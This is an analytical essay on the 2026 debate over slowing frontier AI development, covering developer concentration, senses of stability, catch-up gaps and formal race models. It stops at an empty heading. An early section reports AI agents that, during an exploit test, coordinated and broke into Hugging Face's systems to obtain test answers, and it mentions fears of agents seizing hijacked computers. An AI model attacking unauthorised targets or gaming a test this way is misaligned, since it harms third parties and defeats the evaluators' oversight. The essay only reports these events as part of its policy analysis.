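# Slowing AI to a few leading developers: does it make the world more or less stable?

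## The dispute of 2026 and four meanings of "stable"

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In September 2026, the heads of four of them said publicly that development should slow down. They use the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced capabilities so that safety work and public institutions can catch up. Supporters argue that competition pushes every company to move faster than is safe. Critics reply that a slowdown would protect the leading companies and leave a dangerous technology in very few hands. Each side can call its own course more stable, partly because "stable" has several meanings and the two sides tend to rely on different ones.

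### The frontier developers and why they are few

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also spend the billions a leading model costs, but their results are more mixed. In China, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek are some distance behind.

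The order of the leading developers depends on the measure. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the index of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, Google held the top three places in the week of 16 to 22 November, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the next six. The highest-ranked Chinese model came 22nd in that ranking, which IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had no model in the overall top ten but had four in the top ten of Arena's separate ranking for web interface code, where Alibaba placed ninth. Arena's rankings reflect which answers users prefer, which is only loosely related to what a model could do if misused.

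Positions also change quickly. In May, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies that had been able to pay for a cutting-edge model, named OpenAI and Anthropic as the two leaders, and gave no reason to expect such a model from Meta. In August, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google had fallen behind again. By November, Google led one ranking and Meta was fourth in it. The leaders do displace one another, but the new leaders come from the same short list of companies.

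The list is short mostly for economic reasons. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out that training a large general-purpose model requires an enormous outlay up front, while each answer it then produces costs little. A company can spread that outlay over many customers, and across industries too, because the same model can edit prose, check code and plan holidays. If the whole market yields a gross profit of M a year and a company must spend F a year to stay at the frontier, at most about M/F companies can cover their costs. When F grows faster than M, that number falls towards one, which economists call a natural monopoly. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought it was unclear which would grow faster.

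OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown very quickly since then. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculate that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Their revenue has therefore roughly kept up with their computing costs, but a newcomer faces the same costs without that revenue.

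Money is not the only barrier to entry. Companies with large online platforms hold data that others cannot train on. Researchers prefer employers with enough computing power to try out their ideas, so an entrant has to pay more to hire them away from the leaders. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster and pulls further ahead, unless progress gets harder at the same rate. But xAI, founded in March 2023, reached the top three of a public ranking within 17 months, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend. Entry was cheap then by present standards, though, and they cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's largest model of 2023.

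Some companies that could afford to compete have shown little urgency. Siegler notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are comfortable with others leading. Both companies own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Geography narrows the field further. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. The result is a small oligopoly, with so few developers (roughly two to five) that each reacts to what the others do.

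### From the July letter to the November essay

The events of 2026 began with an accident. In July OpenAI disclosed that its most advanced models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the AI agents (copies of the model working on their own) communicated through a shared software store and together attacked Hugging Face in search of answers to the test.

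The disclosure came only days before a public letter, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. On 28 July, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technical means and governance that pacing would require. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and more people signed over the following days. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory.

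The signatories argued that AI might soon automate AI research, that its capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supported their request, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted only the means to slow down later and were not calling for a change of pace now. OpenAI likewise said that the world would need pacing "at some point in the future", in a post quoted in Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

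Six weeks later, on 12 September, one chief executive dropped that reserve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. First, AI had been helping to build its own successors since about the summer, and progress had accelerated drastically. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

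In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed that an extra year or two spent getting AI systems to behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with the same access as employees, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that these steps would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Much of the later criticism amounts to a hostile reading of that clause.

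Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had endorsed what the lawyer Evan Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, calls variations of the proposal. Miller also reports that Amodei asked for a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that the laboratories could discuss joint limits. Their support varied. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms, according to TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*, but Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly treats as less than support for a policy.

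Product launches went on as before. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early October. These releases are weak evidence of bad faith, since Amodei had said that pacing would not halt training or technical progress, and a cheaper small model hardly advances the frontier.

The politicians who could make a slowdown binding refused to. President Trump, speaking to reporters in Ireland and then posting online on 14 September, said the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson predicted that hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. In remarks quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, instead told the companies to slow down if they found their unreleased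 models frightening, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". In a passage reproduced in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run *Global Times* also criticized the proposal, calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

Smaller AI companies and antitrust specialists increasingly raised a different objection, that a slowdown would strengthen the largest companies. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports several versions. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, said that whoever had the strongest model when an industry-wide freeze began would dominate the market. His institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that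 locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected in particular to a slowdown that companies coordinate privately. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to hold back products the plaintiffs pay for.

Critics on both the left and the right make this objection. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *The American Conservative* predicts that the kind of regulation Amodei wants would produce a cartel, because only large, established firms could afford to comply. Some of these critics, like Amodei, have commercial interests, which explain why each noticed the argument but don't show whether it is sound.

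Amodei returned to the subject in November, after the White House had issued an accord on "super intelligence" recommending steps similar to his first one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would require tests, audits and speed limits in addition to the evaluators, but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also concedes that when his company, Anthropic, leads, it has more influence on rivals' safety practices but accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this problem is worse than Amodei admits, because the "race to the top" would still end with badly inadequate safety standards. Some of Amodei's critics fear that his proposed limits would serve the leading developers, while others doubt that the limits would slow those developers enough.

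### Four senses of "stable"

One meaning of "stable" is *safety*, a low chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI. It is a shared hazard because it would affect everyone, whichever developer caused it. The chance of catastrophe depends on the period considered. If the chance is h each year, the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is (1 − h)^T. At a risk of one per cent a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90 per cent over ten years and 60 per cent over fifty.

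*Durability* means that no party to an arrangement gains by leaving it while the others stay. Game theorists call such an arrangement an equilibrium, and it need not be a good one. If the employees who signed the July letter are right, the race itself is durable, because any company that slows down alone falls behind.

*Resilience* is the capacity to absorb the failure of one part. If one supplier of AI collapses, hospitals and banks with a second supplier can switch. Resilience depends on how many suppliers there are and how independently they fail. Korinek and Vipra found that at the end of 2023 a single company, Nvidia, sold chips to all the leading developers. If five developers depend on one component, a fault in it can make all five fail at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

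*Contestability* means that others can challenge whoever holds power, so that society can reverse its mistakes. Economists call a market contestable when newcomers can enter it, but here the challengers include voters, courts, employees and rival governments as well as competing firms.

These properties come apart, as three imaginary cases show.

| | Safety | Durability | Resilience | Contestability |
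|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting tyranny | Possibly high | High | Usually low | None |
| A safe cartel about to break up | High for now | Low | Depends on the members | Low while it lasts |
| A turbulent market that recovers from every failure | Uncertain | Low for any leader | High | High |

In the tyranny, one ruler or company controls all advanced AI and nobody can remove it. It might run its systems very carefully, and its rule might last for centuries. Many people would call permanent tyranny a catastrophe in itself. They may define the word that way, but "safety" then combines two questions that should stay separate in the dispute over AI: whether anyone survives in control, and who. Even judged by its own aims, the tyranny is vulnerable to error, because if the ruler adopts a bad policy, no independent centre can correct it.

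The cartel could keep the risk of catastrophe low today and still leave it higher over a decade. Suppose its members hold the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent for three years, then fall out and race, raising it to 2 per cent a year for the next seven. The total risk over the decade is about 13 per cent, compared with just under 10 per cent for an unruly market with a steady risk of 1 per cent a year. These figures are only illustrative, and changing one of them reverses the result. If safety research during the first three years halves the later risk to 1 per cent a year, the cartel's total falls to about 7 per cent. A temporary slowdown can therefore be worthwhile, depending on what the developers do with the time and how hard they race afterwards.

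In the turbulent market, companies fail, lose their lead and suffer break-ins, and each time customers move elsewhere and engineers fix the fault. That is a healthy record for an ordinary industry, but it gives little reassurance about catastrophe, because a society that has recovered from every failure so far has not yet had one it cannot recover from.

### Where the two sides differ

In much of the 2026 dispute, the two sides are concerned with different kinds of stability. Amodei is mainly concerned with safety, and with durability insofar as he wants commitments that outsiders can verify. Bedoya and Frosst are talking about contestability. A common rule can lower the chance of catastrophe and also lock out challengers, so their statements do not contradict his. Dave Karpf (2026) holds both views in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious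 harm more likely, but denies that the head of the company now winning the race should decide its speed. Even Hanley and Rao, who reject the antitrust exemption, set out a way to hold safety talks without one.

Other differences are about facts, so agreeing on what "stable" means would not resolve them. Sacks thinks a worried company can slow down by itself, while the July signatories think competitive pressure prevents it. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins presupposes that the race will end and the loser will have no second chance. If he is right, contestability will not survive the race, whether it is fast or slow, and the only question left is who wins. If the lead keeps changing hands, as it did among the American companies this year, a country or company can lose it for a while and still regain it.

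The two opposing cases can be set out as premises. No single participant defends every step of either. The racing argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI carries a shared hazard serious enough to justify giving up some of its benefits, or waiting for them.
2. Extra time before the next level of capability lowers the hazard, provided that developers spend it on safety.
3. Race pressure, the incentive to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival may get there first, stops developers from taking that time alone. The pressure grows with the number of close rivals.
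4. A common rule, a limit on speed that binds every frontier developer at once, would relieve the pressure, and a few developers can agree on such a rule, keep it and submit to checks more easily than many can.
5. Developers outside the rule, above all those in rival states, cannot use the delay to overtake and start the race again.

It follows that a slower frontier with few developers is safer. The claims about numbers in premises 3 and 4 matter more than they seem to, because without them the argument supports pacing but not a small field. Someone could accept that racing is dangerous, favour a common rule for fifty developers, and see no advantage in having only three.

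Against it stands the concentration argument.

1. A slowdown at the frontier causes entrenchment, making it harder for challengers to displace today's leading firms.
2. Entrenched developers of a technology this powerful gain the ability to impose their will on others, first in markets and then perhaps in politics or by force. Economists call the market version monopoly power; the wider danger is concentration of power.
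3. Governments depend on the same few firms for knowledge and access, so regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to supervise. This is regulatory capture.
4. When few developers supply everyone, a flaw or a bad decision at one of them reaches much of society, and there are fewer alternatives to fall back on.
5. Rival states see a foreign oligopoly in control of the technology as a threat, and speed up their own projects.

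The conclusion is that the world becomes less resilient and less contestable. Most of the rest of the argument depends on premise 1, and whether that premise holds depends on the kind of slowdown. Bellamy was describing a freeze of every company at its current position. A limit on only the leaders might let followers close the gap. Entrenchment would then be less of a worry, and anyone making the racing argument would have to account for more close rivals.

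Both arguments could be right, since one is about safety and the other is about resilience and contestability. A reader who accepted both would have to decide how much safety to trade for resilience and contestability. But some critics go further and argue that a few developers whom nobody can challenge will eventually take risks that the public would have refused. On that view, losing contestability makes catastrophe more likely, so the two arguments have opposite conclusions about safety.

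## Which kinds of slowdown leave fewer developers

Slowing frontier AI development is separate from reducing the number of developers at the frontier. A government could license a single developer and let it work as fast as it liked, which would reduce the number without slowing development. If it instead held the leaders to half their present speed, more developers might reach the frontier within a year. How many remain depends mainly on which developers a limit applies to, and the proposals of 2026 differ on that.

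Most proposals to slow AI fit one of four designs. A *freeze* stops every developer. According to NPR, Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has called for something close to this, with the United States and China stopping the training and release of new models until both can be sure of keeping control. A *speed limit on the leaders* slows the most advanced developers and leaves followers free. A *licence* lets only approved developers work above some threshold, and the law may bar the rest outright or set conditions they cannot afford to meet. The fourth is *one developer's own restraint*, which binds nobody else. Merging every project into one would leave fewer developers than any of these, but it is a different kind of proposal.

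### A follower six months behind

In a simple example, two firms each advance one unit of capability a month. The leader is at 6 and the follower is at 0, so the follower is six months behind. The table shows where each would be a year later.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 | 12 | Follower still six months behind |
| Freeze on both | 6 | 0 | Gap unchanged |
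| Leader at half speed | 12 | 12 | Level |
| Licence for the leader only | 18 | 0 | Leader has no rival |
| Leader stops by its own choice | 6 | 12 | Follower took the lead after six months |

With the leader at half speed, the follower gains half a unit a month and needs 12 months to make up six units. More generally, if the leader halves its speed and the follower doesn't slow down, the follower catches up in twice the time it was originally behind.

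At that point the follower is a frontier developer too. If the rule applies only to named companies, the follower continues at full speed and takes the lead, and the frontier soon moves as fast as before. If the rule applies to any company that reaches the frontier, both firms now go at half speed. Only this second rule produces a lasting slowdown, and it leaves two leaders instead of one.

A ceiling on capability, unlike a freeze, lets developers keep advancing until they reach it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Such a ban would set a ceiling somewhere above today's models. Every developer could reach it, the followers some months after the leaders, so the number of developers at the frontier would tend to grow. A ceiling should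 also lower the cost of staying at the frontier, since nobody could train anything beyond it. By Korinek and Vipra's reasoning, the same total profit would then support more companies.

Many supporters of pacing want something milder than any of this. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine. In the example, suppose that AI help with research would soon double the leader's speed to two units a month while the follower stayed at one. After a year the leader would be 18 units ahead. A limit that held the leader to one unit a month would keep the lead at six. The follower would be no closer to the leader than it is today, but the limit would have kept it from falling so far behind that it became irrelevant.

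When one developer holds back on its own, this mostly changes the order of the leaders. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Minyang Jiang of the lending company Credibly made the usual objection that a company that pulls back loses ground to those that keep going. A company that held back for long enough would drop out of the leading group, leaving one fewer leader. The restraint so far is much too small for that. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next system. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only days.

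### The entrenchment objection and Amodei's reply

The smaller companies that spoke to NPR in September were mostly objecting to a freeze. Bellamy thought it would come at a bad time for followers because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Frosst said the leaders would keep their computing power, capital and established routes to customers during a freeze. The search company Perplexity said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position.

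In the worked example, two firms remain after a freeze, so these critics need a further argument to show that the number of developers would fall. Bedoya provides one, predicting that locked-out rivals would sell their businesses or close. The leaders would save the billions that each new model costs. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that selling existing models brings in more money than training new ones, because most business customers do not use the newest models.

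Her observation is also evidence against Bellamy's prediction that whoever has the strongest model will dominate the market. If most customers are content with less than the best, a frozen follower can still compete on price. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. Eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. But closed models, which customers can use only through a provider's service, earned 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The two figures are a year apart and leave out companies that buy directly from a developer, but they suggest that a follower can attract heavy use without earning enough to pay for its next model.

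Bedoya's mechanism therefore threatens start-ups that depend on sales and investors' hopes more than followers with other sources of money. Google and Alibaba can use models to attract customers to their cloud services, and China has a state fund of about $8 billion that supports several developers, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). The United Arab Emirates backs Bellamy's own institute. A long freeze would probably reduce the number of independent companies first, while followers with rich backers would remain.

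Amodei says he is asking for a different kind of slowdown. In a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker, some time after the July letter, he calls the choice between regulation that concentrates AI and freedom that distributes it a false one. He writes that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would restrain "the very best models while not constraining those who are catching up". He says this would hurt the frontier companies' business and help challengers, including the makers of open-weight models. As evidence of good faith, he points to California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and to government testing that is stricter for frontier models than for others.

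The reply is arithmetically right, because limiting only the leaders lets followers gain on them. It doesn't answer Bellamy's objection to an industry-wide freeze, but it doesn't need to, because Amodei also rejects a freeze. Frosst's objection to private coordination is harder to dismiss, because in the second step of Amodei's September plan companies agree on limits among themselves, though with government support. The leaders' agreement would determine whether followers stayed free of limits.

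The reply also seems to conflict with his claim in September that developers need not lose their commercial advantage through pacing, since a limit that helps challengers takes away some of the leaders' advantage. The two statements are consistent if he meant in September that no leader would lose ground to another leader, or if something other than the speed limit holds the challengers back.

### How far behind the followers are

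How soon a challenger could benefit depends on the catch-up gap, which is how far in time a follower's best model lags behind the leader's. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This only approximates the gap between followers and leaders, because some followers also keep their models closed.

The most recent figures on how far open-weight models trail closed ones come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, and are summarized in Japanese by Head Topics. The usual index of model performance changes too often to compare models released years apart, so Raschka scores them all on one fixed version. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in early November, was 64 days behind, and Amazon's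 Ergo was 175 days behind.

By 3 December the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a follower releases something stronger. A figure from a single date can therefore be misleading by a month or more.

Other tests give longer gaps. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Its broader index had earlier shown an average lag of only three months (*open weights vs closed weights models*). *How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public test data, but eight to ten months on private data. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately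 or by accident, which makes a follower look closer than it is.

In September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months, Tom's Hardware reports. It used a measure from the evaluation group METR that finds the tasks a model completes half the time and records how long they take a person.

The estimates put the best open-weight models about three to ten months behind the leaders. If the leaders halved their rate of progress and the followers kept theirs, open-weight models would catch up in about six to twenty months. It would take longer if the leaders have stronger models in-house, because all these estimates count only models that the public can use.

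### Whether followers keep their speed

The sum also assumes that a follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. That is doubtful, because followers learn from leaders' published research and can train their own models on a stronger model's answers (distillation).

Suppose the follower in the example advances by *a* units a month through its own research, plus *b* units for every unit of the leader's lead, because a longer lead leaves more to copy. Its speed is then *a* + *b* × gap. To match the original example, it must advance one unit a month when the gap is six, so *a* + 6*b* = 1. If the leader then slows to half speed, the gap changes each month by 0.5 − *a* − *b* × gap. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the follower's initial progress came from its own research and how much from copying.

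| From its own research | Learned from the leader | After the leader halves its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Level after 12 months |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | Level after about 17 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Gap falls from 6 units to about 2 in a year, but never quite closes |
| 0 | 1 | Gap settles at 3 units, still six months behind |

In the last row, a pure imitator ends up closer to the leader in capability, but its lag in time is unchanged because the leader now takes six months to cover three units. A follower catches up only if its own research, without help from the leader, is faster than the slowed leader's.

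Evidence on how much of the followers' speed comes from the leaders is indirect. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were distilling models illicitly, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT. If the accusations are true, some of the followers' speed comes from the leaders' models, but the accusations don't show how much.

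In Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed the leaders by 71 days at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days in early 2025, Kimi K3 by 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64. Yet Amodei says that the leaders' progress became drastically faster from about the summer of 2026. If the followers had been progressing at a fixed speed of their own, they should have fallen further behind. The lag could have stayed within a few months because followers learn from the leader, or because their own models had begun to speed up their research in the same way.

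Mozilla's estimates are more favourable to the followers. On METR's measure, the length of task that open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months without a slowdown, and in about five months if the closed models' doubling time were twice as long. Extending trends like this is risky, though, and here too some of the open models' speed may depend on progress in closed models.

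Some of the leaders' advantages are also hard for followers to copy. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes training a model directly on its users' reactions as the first clear technical area in which closed developers could pull away. Leaders under a speed limit would keep their users, so they could go on collecting these reactions while their models improved more slowly.

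### The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days

The effect on followers also depends on the kind of slowdown. If leaders delay releasing their models, followers have fewer answers to learn from, but they lose very little if leaders release on time and are only barred from using the new model in their own research. Amodei's main proposal for a speed limit is of the second kind.

His November essay, which Lifland quotes at length, proposes a waiting period that would begin when a developer had a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than before. It would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. During that time, nobody could use the new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, but the developer's researchers could keep working with the previous model. The rule would therefore most slow the developers whose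 progress depended most on AI. It is aimed at the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment and may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The effect on the field would probably be modest. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. In his model, full automation of AI research is then delayed by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions. If an unhindered follower were three months behind, a two-month delay would narrow the gap but not close it. The follower might catch up by the time nearly all white-collar work is automated.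 A follower six or seven months behind would still not have caught up by then.

As Amodei words it, the wait applies to frontier models, so a company well behind the leaders could keep using its own best model in research. It might also use a leader's new model if the leader sold access during the wait, but the leader can refuse. Anthropic already limits the use of Claude Fable 5 for developing frontier AI, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

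The effect then depends on how a law defines "frontier". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress sets its threshold at models trained with 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), a count of the arithmetic used in training. Today's leading models take about 10^27, a hundred times as much, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. Sacks has attacked the draft on this ground since October. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he says that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

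A fixed computing threshold catches more companies as training grows. A developer whose largest model used a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 months if it quadrupled its training compute each year. Compliance costs also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Assessments and audits costing $20 million a year would take up 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion annual budget, but 20 per cent of a $100 million one. For the smaller company, the rule would work much like a licence it could not afford. Exempting companies with low revenue, as SB 53 does, solves most of this problem, but a revenue test alone would also exempt a state-funded laboratory with a frontier model and little revenue.

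But Sacks's criticism applies to the draft bill, and the wait is a separate proposal. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, said in October that the company had not settled whether or how to turn the ideas on pacing into policy because they were too new. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. So the wait has no legal threshold yet. If Congress used the 10^25 figure, followers above it would have to wait with the leaders and would lose the advantage Amodei promises them.

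Another part of his November outline could reduce the number of developers even with a well-placed threshold. He would let an agency block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. This would restrict only the leaders at first, but each follower that reached those capabilities would also, in effect, need the agency's permission to continue. A follower with a small safety team might not get it unless the leaders published the methods they had used to meet the requirement.

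Amodei also doesn't want all followers to catch up. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he would combine the domestic rules with controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, blocks on Chinese access to data centres abroad, protection for the leaders' technical secrets and a crackdown on distillation. His main reason is that he doesn't want an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. But nearly all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these measures would slow many of the challengers that a limit on the leaders is supposed to help. Tighter secrecy and the crackdown on distillation could also slow American followers, to the extent that they borrow from the leaders. The companies free to catch up would mostly be American or allied, and on the available figures they have further to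 go. Amazon's Ergo came out 175 days behind the closed models, compared with 64 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

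## Why more developers might mean a more dangerous race

A limit that lets followers catch up puts more developers at the frontier, which is dangerous according to the racing argument. Economists and philosophers have built formal models that support this view, and some that don't. There is no record of AI catastrophes to test these models against, so they are useful mainly for showing what one has to assume to conclude that fewer developers are safer.

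### Capability, safety and enmity

Much of this literature goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The race ends there, so only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

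A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anything about capabilities, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so the team cuts safety to that level, or stays completely safe if μ/(en) is above 1. When it is below 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as μ grows, because capability then matters more to who wins and a team gains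 less by cutting safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
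| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Going from two teams to five usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of five is less likely to be weak than the winner of two. When all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on its margin over the runner-up, and the average margin shrinks as teams are added. With μ at 1, it is a third for two teams and a sixth for five.

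The table also shows that the race is safest when teams know least about where they stand, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows how close its rivals are can tell when cutting corners on safety would help it win.

Today's frontier developers are closest to the bottom row, where adding teams always increases the danger. Public rankings show how their released AI models compare, although each company knows less about what its rivals keep in-house. But the race model assumes that the losers can do nothing once one team wins. In 2026, the lead among the American companies changed several times. If a loser can retake the lead, losing to a rival is less bad, which in the race model means lower enmity and less reason to skimp on safety.

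Policy can also reduce enmity directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by all the teams that the winner will give a share τ of its profits to good causes. This multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw), where w measures how much the teams dislike seeing the money go to those causes, on the same scale as enmity. If the winner gives away half and w is 0.4, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.31. For five teams in the bottom row with μ at 1, the chance of disaster then drops from 67 to 52 per cent. Cutting the field from five teams to two instead would lower it to 42 per cent, so the pledge achieves more than half of that reduction without removing any team.

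### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

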